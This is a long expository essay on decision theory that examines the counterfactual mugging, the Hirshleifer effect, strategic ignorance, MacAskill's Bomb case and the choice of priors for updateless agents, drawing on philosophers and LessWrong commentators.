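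In the numerical example, everyone will have 200 units of corn in the good state, which has a probability of 60%, and 80 in the bad one. Someone who secretly learns that the good state is coming can sell their claims to bad-state corn, which only they know are worthless, and use the proceeds to buy more good-state corn. They end up with about 333 units. If everyone learns the same thing at once, prices adjust immediately and people keep what they had, so public news is worth nothing to this community.

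Public news can lower everyone's expected utility when people have different endowments. Suppose a hill farmer harvests 160 sacks in a wet year and 40 in a dry year, while a valley farmer harvests 40 in a wet year and 160 in a dry one. The two kinds of year are equally likely, and both farmers are risk-averse, with utility equal to the logarithm of what they have. Before they know the weather, they agree to split the total, so each is sure of 100 sacks. If a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who can now expect 160 sacks has no reason to share. An even chance of 160 or 40 sacks is worth the same to these farmers as 80 for certain, so each would give up as many as 20 sacks to delay the forecast until they had signed.

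This is now known as the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer called the risk that the early announcement adds "distributive risk". *Risk sharing with private and public information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) describes the conventional reading that better information about future incomes removes the opportunity to insure against them.

The result depends on when the news arrives. An announcement does no harm if people have already traded to the position they want, which Hirshleifer thought was the more reasonable assumption. The result also weakens if people can produce things. If the forecast allowed the farmers to plant more suitable crops and raised every harvest by over 25%, they would want to hear it even if it meant losing their insurance. In *The Two Faces of Information*, Gaballo and Ordonez model this kind of trade-off, in which public information helps people protect themselves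 against shocks but makes it harder to share the risk.

The harm in Hirshleifer's model comes from how other people react. A farmer gains nothing by privately ignoring the forecast, because the neighbour will still refuse to share. The harm also depends on the farmers disliking risk. Their average harvest is 100 sacks with or without the forecast, so they would lose nothing if they cared only about the average. Nesov's agent loses $4,950 on average by updating, even if it is indifferent to risk.

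The two problems are more alike if the farmers have heard the forecast but have signed nothing. The unlucky farmer could ask for 60 sacks on the grounds that they would have given 60 had the weather gone the other way. Two updateless farmers who could reliably foresee each other's policies would each hand over the sacks when lucky, so they would keep their insurance without a contract. If one farmer always shares when lucky and the other always refuses, the one who shares ends up with 100 sacks in a good year and 40 in a bad one, which is worse than not sharing at all.

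### Keeping a later self in the dark

People can also have reason to withhold information from themselves. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), Carrillo and Mariotti study someone who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may harm them later. This person doesn't know how harmful it is, but can find out more for free. Their preferences are *time-inconsistent*, which here means they give extra weight to the present, so tomorrow they will be more tempted than they would like today. They also can't commit to what they will later consume or learn.

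A similar example shows why such a person might refuse a free test. A smoker will decide tomorrow whether to smoke. Smoking would give 10 units of pleasure immediately and do either 15 or 35 units of harm years later, with equal probability. The smoker always gives future effects half the weight of present ones.

Today, the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the smoker weighs them equally and hopes to abstain, since even the lower harm outweighs the pleasure. Tomorrow, the pleasure will count in full and the harm by half. Without a test, the expected harm is 25 units, which will count as 12.5, so the smoker will abstain. If a test shows that the harm is 15, it will count as only 7.5, and the smoker will choose to smoke. From today's point of view, that is a net loss of 5 units. If the test shows that the harm is 35, the smoker will abstain, as they would have without the test. The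 test can only change tomorrow's choice for the worse, so today the smoker is better off not taking it.

Such a person is sometimes better off knowing. If the possible harms were 5 and 45 units, the average would still be 25, and the smoker would still abstain without a test. But a result of 5 would lead them to smoke, which they would approve of even today, so they should take the test.

In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, the decision recurs, and the person at each point in time is a separate player in a game against their later selves. Carrillo and Mariotti find that these players may stop learning at certain levels of belief, and that every equilibrium where they do is better for them than the one where they learn everything. (In the one-off example, by contrast, tomorrow's smoker would rather have the test result.) Brocas and Carrillo (2000) add in a review that people with such preferences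 may make an irreversible investment they expect to lose money on, because it protects them from information they would later acquire and act on.

This closely resembles the dynamic inconsistency in the mugging, but the smoker's two selves disagree even when they know the same things. If both knew that the harm was 15 units, today's self would still say no and tomorrow's would still say yes. Nesov's agent wants money throughout, and would make the same choice before and after the toss if it used the same probabilities. The smoker's case also involves no predictor. Refusing the test helps because of what the smoker will later do, and it would help even if no one else knew about it.

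### Whether an updateless agent ever needs to stay ignorant

If ignorance is a substitute for restraint, an agent with enough restraint shouldn't need to stay ignorant. Yudkowsky made this point in a LessWrong comment, objecting to the idea that updateless agents refuse to learn things or fear information. On Yudkowsky's account, learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent can learn anything and still carry out its plan. Yudkowsky holds that information can harm only agents that update, except when a perverse agent gives up some of its own value to punish others just for having learned something.

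The reply is right about Nesov's problem, the card game and Maria's group. An updateless player A can look at the card and keep it hidden, and an updateless Maria can believe that the coin probably landed tails and still say nay. Updating agents would do better in both cases if they had to answer before seeing a card or learning whether they were deciders.

Restraint can also be worth more than ignorance. Suppose the harm from smoking could be 5, 15 or 55 units, each with a probability of one third. A smoker who refuses the test that would reveal the harm abstains and gains nothing. One who takes it and gives in to temptation gains 5 units by smoking when the harm is 5 and loses 5 by smoking when it is 15, for an average of zero. One who takes it and does what today's self would want smokes only when the harm is 5, and gains about 1.7 units on average. This requires slightly more than updatelessness,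 because the smoker has to keep earlier preferences as well as earlier probabilities.

The reply applies less widely to dealings between people. In Hirshleifer's model the neighbour's updating destroys the insurance, and one farmer's restraint can't restore it. A rival who responds to someone's knowledge isn't always perverse, either. Suppose the union leader polls the workers, finds that they would accept the first offer, and is determined to hold out regardless. Holding out works only if management believes the leader will do it. Managers who know about the poll may reasonably expect that the leader will give in and that they will gain by refusing to raise their offer. Omega could see that the leader would hold out, but human negotiators usually can't. It is often easier to convince people that you don't know something than that you know it and won't act on it, so ignorance can be useful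 even to someone who doesn't need it for self-control.

Some information also does harm without influencing any decision. Golman and colleagues mention a speaker who avoids watching a recording of an earlier talk for fear of losing confidence just before an important address. Committing to ignore what the recording showed wouldn't help if watching it made the speaker's voice shake.

But Yudkowsky's answer holds up well for an idealised agent whose policy others can foresee. Such an agent has to decide which facts its actions should depend on. Martín Soto, the researcher whose post prompted Yudkowsky's comment, accepts that an updateless agent can learn freely but argues that this decision involves a trade-off no agent can escape.

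## Objections to paying once the coin has landed

Nesov's agent already knows that the coin landed tails before it considers which facts its actions should depend on in general. Critics of paying think this knowledge is reason enough to keep the $100, but they give quite different arguments, some much better than others.

### A certain loss

When Omega asks for the money, the agent already knows how the coin landed, and knows that it will lose $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a principle for such cases called *Guaranteed Payoffs*. An agent that is certain what state the world is in, and certain what it would get from each act, should choose the act that gets it the most. Paying Omega violates this principle. MacAskill states the principle without mentioning probability or causation,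 so followers of CDT and EDT can both accept it.

Ignoring information doesn't always look this bad, as Parfit's hitchhiker showed. Abram Demski's example of an "all-upside" case, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent thinks faster than the predictor and can work out the prediction before choosing. An agent that acts on this knowledge will take both boxes whatever the prediction is. Even a slow predictor can foresee that, so it leaves box B empty. An agent that ignores the prediction and takes only box B gets the million.

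In the counterfactual mugging, a "mixed-upside" case, the gains go to other possible selves that the paying agent no longer believes in. Demski calls the claim that paying has a higher expected value "quite subjective" because it rests entirely on the agent's prior. One reader replied that the gains go to other possible selves in all-upside cases too. On this reader's view, the mugging is different because the agent that loses will exist whatever it does, whereas an agent in an all-upside case can prevent its own bad situation from arising by choosing differently.

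Demski still defends the standard by which paying is right. Replying to MacAskill, Demski compares Guaranteed Payoffs to complaining about a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. A bet at good odds was a good bet even if it lost. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. Nesov's story does so with a fair coin toss, followed by a request for $100 if the coin lands tails. If someone removes the toss and leaves only the choice of whether to hand over $100, a CDT or EDT agent will see the same problem as before, but an updateless agent will see a different one and keep its money.

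The comparison with gambling shows that paying isn't simply a confusion, but a gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, because the casino already has the chips. Nesov's agent still has the $100, so it is more like someone who has bet on credit with a bookmaker who can't collect. Many people would say that this gambler should pay, but mostly because the gambler agreed to the bet, which Nesov's agent never did.

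MacAskill has another argument against judging choices by the prior. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that judging by your prior would absurdly have you choose avocado. This argument fails because, as Demski points out, the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Judging by the prior means ranking ways of responding to evidence, and this policy ranks above choosing avocado regardless of what you learn.

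Defenders of paying accept that the payment benefits nobody the agent believes to exist, but they deny that this settles whether the agent should pay. The thought experiment doesn't resolve this disagreement.

### Good dispositions and bad acts

A critic can accept that it is good to be an agent that would pay and still think it irrational to pay. The philosophers David Gauthier and Derek Parfit disagreed about whether both judgements can be true. Gauthier held that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. Richard Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts one of Parfit's counterexamples.

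Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and everyone can tell. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Everyone can tell this too, and Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe anyway. Joe ignores him, and both of them die. Chappell argues that Joe was right to take the pill, but that this doesn't make it a good idea to ignore the last threat.

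The distinction between disposition and act is less favorable to someone who pays Omega than to Joe. Joe's disposition had protected him for a while. An agent that first hears of Omega's offer after tails has never gained anything from its willingness to pay, so it isn't clear that it should regard the disposition as a good one. MacAskill's alternative to FDT is to apply CDT to everything one might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules, so that an act can be wrong even though it comes from the right sort of character. But Schmied notes that this approach doesn't support any kind of willingness to pay in Nesov's problem. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, the disposition to pay is worth −$100, just like the act. The verdict "good disposition, bad act" fits an agent that could have prepared for Omega, but in Nesov's problem the disposition looks good only when judged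 by the probabilities from before the toss.

Some critics add that Omega rewards irrationality. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that people are sometimes better off being irrational. Chappell imagines a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose reasoning is good enough. People in that world would be better off reasoning badly, but their reasoning would still be flawed.

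A reply under Chappell's post explains, though, that the demon responds to how people think, whereas predictors like Omega respond only to what they would do. Choosing a different act therefore wouldn't help anyone escape the demon. But anyone who would hand over the $100 would get the $10,000 on heads, whether they would pay because they follow UDT, out of kindness, or because they had misheard the question.

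Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar distinction when they claim that FDT agents do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. MacAskill objects that they can't say exactly which problems these are. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor that gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is a weak objection to comparing whole policies, because an agent that does so would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it thought this predictor was common enough.

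The charge that Omega rewards irrationality therefore adds little to the first objection. Omega rewards a willingness to pay, and paying is irrational only if the certainty of losing money makes it irrational.

### An agent that knows it will refuse

Critics of refusing usually say that it makes an agent dynamically inconsistent, because the agent plans to pay and then changes its mind. An agent can avoid this inconsistency by never planning to pay.

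*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* distinguishes four ways an agent can relate its choices at different times. A *naive* agent solves the problem afresh at each point and doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. A *sophisticated* agent, following an idea of the economist Robert Strotz, predicts what it will choose later and plans around that. A *resolute* agent, in Edward McClennen's sense, updates its beliefs but carries out the plan it made earlier, whereas an *updateless* agent needs no earlier plan.

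Suppose each agent hears of Omega's offer before Omega makes its prediction, and can spend $50 on an enforceable contract to pay Omega if asked. The last column shows what happens if the agent hears of the offer only after the coin lands tails.

| Agent | Buys the contract? | Expected winnings | If it first hears of the offer after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No, because it expects to pay anyway | $0 | Refuses |
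| Sophisticated | Yes, because it expects to refuse otherwise | $4,900 | Refuses |
| Resolute | No, because it will keep to its plan | $4,950 | Refuses, having no plan to keep |
| Updateless | No, because it will pay anyway | $4,950 | Pays |

Without a contract, the sophisticated agent regards "pay if asked" as a plan it can't carry out. It plans to refuse and then refuses, which is worth $0. Before the toss, it still wishes it were going to pay. But it never makes a plan that it later abandons, which is all dynamic consistency requires in one common philosophical sense.

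This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, so a defender of paying has to argue from the cost of refusing instead. Before the toss, the sophisticated agent knows that it is worse off because of how it will choose later, and it would rewrite its decision rule if it could. It can reply that being in a bad position doesn't mean it chooses badly. After tails, it no longer wants to rewrite the rule, and it has $100 more than an agent that pays.

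*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* summarises a principle from the philosopher Brian Weatherson that would make planning and acting agree. According to the principle, if a problem has only one real choice, an act that is rational to plan for some situation must still be rational once the agent is in that situation. "What should I do if Omega asks?" and "Omega has asked, so what should I do?" are then the same question. Defenders of resolute choice disagree, because they think the first question is about a whole gamble, part of whose value lies in a branch the agent may never reach, while the second is about what remains of the gamble. Even if the questions are the same, the principle doesn't settle the answer, since an agent could satisfy it by planning to refuse and refusing, or by planning to pay and paying.

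Brian Hedden would give the earlier plan no special authority. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he argues that we evaluate the rationality of a person at a single time, a "time-slice", rather than a person extended over many years. For this purpose, your relation to yourself yesterday does not differ importantly from your relation to somebody else. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the two claims that make up the view in Hedden's later book: all requirements of rationality concern a single time, and your beliefs about your attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

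Before the toss, you would have wanted yourself to pay, but on this view that matters no more than a stranger wanting you to pay. You might defer to a stranger who knew more than you did, but your earlier self knew less, since it hadn't heard how the coin landed.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) replies that at least one requirement of rationality extends over time, namely the requirement to fill in the details of plans one has only sketched. Someone who has decided to spend May in Rome, for example, should at some point work out how to get there. That may well be right, but it doesn't support paying, because Nesov's agent has no plan to fill in.

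Hedden's view is a serious problem for resolute choice and for anyone who would pay out of loyalty to their past self, but it is less of a problem for updateless choice. An updateless agent's rule applies at a single time, so the agent could come into existence when Omega speaks, with no past self to be loyal to, and still choose the act that belongs to the best policy by its prior. A critic who uses Hedden's view to argue against paying would still have to show that the agent should rank its options at that time by its updated probabilities, which is the point in dispute.

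### The bomb in the left box

Paying in the counterfactual mugging costs only $100, and some people may be willing to pay that for the sake of a principle. MacAskill devised a case in which the best policy seems to require something much worse.

You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you, and she put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

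A CDT or EDT agent pays the $100 to take Right. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left. A policy of taking Left does have the lower expected cost. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million, that policy has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $10 million, far less than a cent, while a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Even if the predictor were wrong once in a million cases, the expected cost of the policy of taking Left would be only $10.

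Some defenders reply that MacAskill has misapplied the theory. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Wei Dai pointed out that it doesn't specify what the simulated you sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, it will take Left. Anyone who then sees a real bomb has met one of the predictor's rare mistakes and should take Right, which is also what UDT recommends. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) raised a similar problem with the note. If the predictor always left an honest note, you could make her wrong every time by doing the opposite of what it predicts, so she can't both always leave one and be nearly infallible. In the commenter's model, where notes are extremely rare, the best policy is to take Left if there is no note and Right if a note says there is a bomb.

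These replies are correct about MacAskill's version of the case, but the problem remains in Schmied's version, which makes both boxes transparent and has the predictor consider only what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left. An agent that follows the best policy will then take Left even when it can see the bomb.

Demski's reply works for either version. By stipulation, people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, so Demski sees nothing implausible in being someone who would take Left. Someone who does find a bomb there has lost a bet that they had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing.

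In this respect, updateless agents fare better in Bomb than in the mugging. Someone who would take Left will almost certainly never lose anything by it, whereas someone who would pay Omega has an even chance of losing $100. Bomb seems worse because the possible loss is so terrible, but we can make the mugging just as terrible by changing the stakes. Suppose Omega asks for your life if the coin lands tails, and saves three strangers if it lands heads, but only if you would have given your life on tails. If you value every life equally, agreeing saves a net one life on average. But if the coin lands tails, you have to die and nobody is saved.

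Bentham's Bulldog has an example in which the agent does benefit. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time. If waking has value W to you and losing the leg has disvalue L, the policy of cutting it off is worth 0.999 × (W − L) and the policy of keeping it is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting is the better policy as long as W is at least slightly greater than L. The case is like Parfit's hitchhiker, except that your sacrifice doesn't benefit anyone who has helped you. People who would pay the driver but keep the leg may be paying out of gratitude.

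The argument from Bomb relies on the feeling that it would be crazy to take Left. *How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that decision theorists should weigh the reasons for and against each act, rather than start with their intuitive verdicts about cases and look for a theory that fits them. This weakens the argument from Bomb, but it also weakens any argument for updateless choice that relies on people wanting to pay the driver.

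Schwarz's criticism of FDT relies on a less extreme case. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because you have already received the threat, and refusing can no longer prevent it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

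The two sides also measure success differently. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's threat, those who would pay do far better than those who would refuse, but they do worse among everyone who might have received it. Likewise, refusers are $100 ahead of payers among people Omega has asked for money, but $4,950 behind on average among everyone who takes part in the toss. Schwarz and Demski each propose a standard that favours their own theory. Schwarz thinks a good test would look at how well a theory does across many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", while Demski thinks that how agents come to be in a problem is part of the problem.

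Schwarz gives another case, specific to FDT. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents didn't have children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent has none and is happier. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* accepts that successful agents would have children in this case. Like someone who pays Omega, these agents accept a loss to influence something whose outcome they already know.

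Schwarz wrote much of this criticism as a referee for a philosophy journal, which rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), later published in a leading journal, presents the theory as a solution to counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

Schwarz also suggests changing what the agent wants as another way to get the benefits of refusing blackmail. A proud person who would rather bring down the blackmailer than give in can refuse on ordinary causal grounds. An agent could similarly pay Omega without being updateless if it had different beliefs about its situation or cared about different things.

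### Whether you might be the simulation

An agent that thinks it may be Omega's simulation has an ordinary reason to pay, because its payment might cause the original to receive $10,000. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* uses this argument as its main defence of FDT in both Bomb and the counterfactual mugging.

The post compares the mugging to Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, depending on the result. When you wake, you can't tell which room it is. You may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, and it makes no sense to ask what you should do "given tails", because you don't know that the coin landed tails. According to the post, you don't know this in the mugging either, because if the coin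 landed heads, Omega is simulating you, and a simulated Omega is telling you that it landed tails.

This argument works if Omega predicts by running a simulation of the agent, and if the simulation can't tell that it is one and cares about the original's money. But the argument fits badly with Nesov's stipulation that Omega is absolutely honest. If the coin landed heads, the simulated Omega falsely says that it landed tails. An agent that trusts that statement even inside a simulation can conclude that the coin landed tails and that it is the real agent.

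A commenter under the post asked what would happen if the predictor in Bomb studied your brain carefully instead of simulating you. An FDT agent would apparently still take Left, but you would no longer have any reason to think you might be a simulation. One could answer that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, but that is a large claim about minds. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious can be sure they are real.

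An agent can also make a mistake by counting the reward twice when Omega runs two simulations. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads, so that a policy of paying loses $0.50 on average. Omega runs the two simulations if the coin lands heads. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be either simulation or the real agent gives itself a two-thirds chance of being simulated. It might then value paying at ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101, or $33, and pay. But the two simulations earn only one reward between them. If the agent credits each with $50, it values paying at about −$0.33 and refuses.

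Even an agent that may well be a simulation has no reason to pay if it cares only about itself. Dai thinks this matters in a version of Bomb where the simulation also sees a bomb. A selfish person could reason that if they are the simulation, they will cease to exist whatever they choose, and if they are real, taking Left will kill them. They should therefore take Right. An updateless agent can't reason like this. Its utility function assigns values to whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks one person as "me", so the agent has to care about its copies as much as itself.

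Dai suspects that people have selfish values of this kind. Someone replied that even a selfish person would commit, before opening their eyes, to taking Left. Dai agreed, but noted that a person who had made no such commitment could still call it rational to take Right. Dai wasn't sure how to answer that person.

### Caring somewhat about heads

An agent needn't choose between ignoring the heads branch completely and giving it full weight. Let w be the weight it gives to a dollar on heads, relative to a dollar on tails, after it has seen tails. An agent that updates in the usual way has a w of 0, and an updateless agent has a w of 1. With a fair coin and a perfect Omega, an agent should pay if

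w × reward > cost.

At the standard sums, w must exceed $100 ÷ $10,000 = 0.01 for paying to be worthwhile, so someone who cares about the heads branch even a fiftieth as much as the tails branch should pay. If the reward is only $101, w must exceed $100 ÷ $101, or about 0.99. A fully updateless agent would still pay, but almost anyone else would refuse.

Partial concern limits the conflict between planning and acting but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent weighs both branches equally before the toss, then lowers the weight of heads to w times that of tails once it sees tails. It will plan to pay but later refuse only if the reward is between $100 and $100 ÷ w.

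| Weight on heads (w) | Reward must exceed | Most the agent can lose on average by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $200 | $50 |
| 0.1 | $1,000 | $450 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 0 | No reward is enough | No limit |

An agent with a weight of one half would turn down some marginally good deals but accept all the very good ones. If it refused to pay $100 when the reward was $101, it would give up only 50 cents on average.

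Partial concern might make sense for someone who has both selfish and unselfish goals. Suppose you give half of any money you receive to charity and spend the rest on yourself. Once you know the coin landed tails, you might stop caring about the pleasures you would have had on heads but still care about what the charity could have done. Your w would then be one half. This is a peculiar kind of generosity, though, because Nesov's coin is deterministic. There is no other branch of reality in which the charity gets the money, so your willingness to pay does not help the people it would have served.

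It is also unclear what would determine w. Weights of 0 and 1 at least correspond to simple rules, while a weight of 0.3 seems to reflect how strongly someone happens to feel. That may be acceptable if w describes what an agent values, since people can care about one thing 0.3 times as much as another without having to justify it. But then two agents who have the same beliefs and value money equally could disagree about whether to pay, and neither would be mistaken.

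## Which starting beliefs the agent should use

An updateless agent does what looked best beforehand, but this rule is incomplete until we specify when "beforehand" was and what the agent knew then. The usual calculation for Nesov's problem uses the even odds of a fair coin, which assumes that the agent knows about the offer but not the result. Nesov's agent was never in that state of knowledge. To construct it, we have to take what the agent knows now and remove the result of the toss, and it isn't obvious why we should remove only that.

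### Three starting points

The agent could rank policies using what it knew just before the toss, together with a description of the offer. It could instead use what it knew when it adopted its decision rule, which for a program might be when someone switched it on. Or it could go back to before it had any evidence and use a very broad prior that gives some probability to every world it can describe.

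All three recommend paying if Omega tossed an ordinary coin this morning. Their recommendations differ if the agent learned something about the coin along the way. The table assumes that the agent gives heads a probability of one half until it learns otherwise.

| The coin | Just before the toss | When the agent adopted its rule | Before any evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tossed this morning | Pay | Pay | Pay |
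| Two-tailed, as the agent learned after adopting its rule but before the toss | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Two-tailed, as the agent knew before adopting its rule | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Ordinary, tossed a century ago, with a result the agent read about before adopting its rule | No answer, since the agent didn't exist | Refuse | Pay |

The age of the toss makes no difference by itself. If nobody had looked at the century-old coin, it would work as well as one tossed this morning. The fact that Nesov's coin is deterministic doesn't matter by itself either. Someone who knew the position of every particle could have worked out that it wouldn't land heads, but the agent didn't know this at any of the three starting points, so it still gives heads a probability of one half and pays. The agent would refuse only if its starting beliefs already included the result, or enough information to make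 heads very unlikely.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, reports talking to many updateless decision theorists for a week and finding no agreement on how far back the agent should go for its starting beliefs. Wyeth thinks the strongest view, and perhaps the original one, is to go back as far as possible, even to before the agent existed, because others may have reasoned about the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. At that point the agent would know only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason, so any fault in its prior could affect everything it does.

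Wyeth finds it more sensible to use the beliefs the agent has when it comes into existence, or shortly afterwards, once it knows some basic facts. Wyeth says the agent can't make all its commitments at that moment because no real agent could think through every possible commitment at once. It has to work them out later, as problems arise, while still judging them by its earlier beliefs.

### A marble whose colour was settled long ago

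The LessWrong user MBlume raised the question of starting points within months of Nesov's post, in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009). MBlume asked readers willing to pay Omega where the one half in their calculation came from.

In MBlume's version, an urn holds one marble, either red or blue, and Omega looks at it. If it is red, Omega may give the agent 1,000 units of utility, and if it is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000. Red therefore corresponds to heads. The agent has spent years investigating the marble, and its estimate has gone up and down. Unknown to the agent, other people have been running a prediction market on the colour, and Omega now produces a chart of the prices.

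Because the stakes are equal, paying is the better policy only if the probability of red is above one half, so whether the agent should pay can easily depend on which starting beliefs it uses. Suppose the agent began with no idea, was 70% confident in red when it adopted its decision rule, and was only 20% confident by the time Omega looked. The market's estimate, based on more information, was 0.5%.

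| Whose beliefs, and when | Probability of red | Value of paying, equal stakes | Value of paying, Nesov's sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's, before any evidence | 50% | 0 | $4,950 |
| The agent's, when it adopted its rule | 70% | 400 | $6,970 |
| The agent's, just before Omega looked | 20% | −600 | $1,920 |
| The market's, just before Omega looked | 0.5% | −990 | −$49.50 |
| The agent's, after Omega's report | 0% | −1,000 | −$100 |

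With Nesov's amounts, the choice of starting beliefs usually doesn't affect the decision, because a $10,000 reward justifies a $100 payment at any probability above 1 in 101. The market price is still low enough to change the decision. The agent could have known that price but didn't, and the rule of doing "what looked best beforehand" doesn't specify whether to count information that was available only to other people.

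Some readers saw no special difficulty. One gave the usual advice to do the best you can with all the information you have, and another thought the agent should obviously use its current probability. But the agent now believes that the marble is blue, so if it follows this advice, it will refuse. Another commenter explained that the calculation needs the probability of red given that Omega set up the arrangement, not given everything the agent knows when it has to choose, so looking in the urn after Omega has revealed the colour doesn't change the probability to use.

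The same commenter pointed out that hindsight bias raises a similar question in law. A court deciding whether a factory owner was careless has to ask how likely an explosion seemed beforehand. It must ignore the fact that the factory exploded but consider the warnings the owner received, and it may have to decide whether to include warnings the owner ought to have read. Courts can decide what to include by asking what they want the law to encourage. An agent deciding which of its past beliefs to obey has no such outside purpose to consult, unless it uses its present beliefs to choose.

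### No-mega

The earliest starting point has another problem, which a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated with a rival to Omega called No-mega. No-mega is just as honest and reliable, but it asks for nothing and offers no choices. It predicts whether you would have paid if Omega had asked you for $100, and it gives you $10,000 only if you would have refused.

The commenter then imagined a box marked with a number p. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. You can commit yourself before opening the box. Paying Omega if asked is worth $4,950 whenever Omega comes out, and refusing is worth $10,000 whenever No-mega does. So

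EU(pay) = (1 − p) × $4,950

EU(refuse) = p × $10,000.

Paying is the better policy only if p is below 4,950 ÷ 14,950, or about 0.33. (Another commenter arrived at 9/29, or about 0.31, by counting in thousands of dollars and entering the $100 payment as 1, which makes it $1,000.)

An agent should pay if No-mega is less than about half as likely as Omega, however unlikely they both are. If its prior gives each one chance in a trillion, it should refuse, so it can't dismiss No-mega just for being far-fetched.

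It could, however, consider other far-fetched beings. One reader brought up a "MetaOmega" that gives $10,000 to exactly those people No-mega would give nothing. Let o, n and m be the prior probabilities of Omega, No-mega and MetaOmega, and suppose that at most one of them exists. Paying is then the better policy if

$4,950 × o + $10,000 × m > $10,000 × n.

If No-mega and MetaOmega are equally likely, they cancel out and the agent pays. The objection therefore works only if there is some reason to think that beings that reward refusal are more likely than beings that reward payment.

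An agent that updates can ignore all of this once it meets Omega, but an updateless agent can't, because it still gives weight to worlds that its observations have ruled out, and No-mega's world may be one of them.

### Whether the agent can use its evidence of Omega

The natural reply is that someone who has met Omega has excellent evidence for Omega and none for No-mega. But an agent that may use this evidence seems free to use its evidence about the coin too. The LessWrong post *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents this as a dilemma. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, it's unclear why it shouldn't also update on tails. If it doesn't update, all that matters is which policy was best by the prior it had before learning anything about the world.

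No-mega doesn't have to be in the same world as Omega to reward an agent. It rewards people for how they *would* respond to Omega's request, so an agent's response to Omega can earn it money in worlds where Omega doesn't exist. One attempted solution leaves out these worlds. It argues that an updateless agent's policy can respond to what it sees, so the agent is choosing a response to Omega's request, and worlds where Omega makes the request are surely more common than worlds where Omega makes it while No-mega is also watching. That comparison is correct, but No-mega can also reward the agent in worlds without Omega, which one participant in the thread under Nesov's post admitted to having overlooked.

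A better reply is that many broad priors make No-mega less likely than Omega. These priors favour worlds with short descriptions, and a full description of No-mega has to include Omega's offer and add a rule for rewarding people who would turn it down. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a world's probability. If No-mega takes one more digit to describe than Omega, it is half as likely, which is slightly too likely for paying to be the better policy. With two extra digits it is a quarter as likely, and the agent should pay. An updateless agent can accept this argument because it doesn't rely on having met Omega. But the argument only works against rivals whose descriptions mention Omega. A world that rewards people for always acting on their latest information might be quite simple to describe, and it would also reward refusing to pay.

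The agent could instead start from a point at which it knew about Omega but not about the toss, which is how people normally read the thought experiment. One reply to the dilemma is that Nesov made Omega trustworthy to keep other possibilities out, and that if rival predictors get in anyway, one should change the thought experiment. That is a reasonable way to test a decision theory, since no test could isolate anything if critics could add new beings to it. But it doesn't settle where an agent outside a thought experiment should start.

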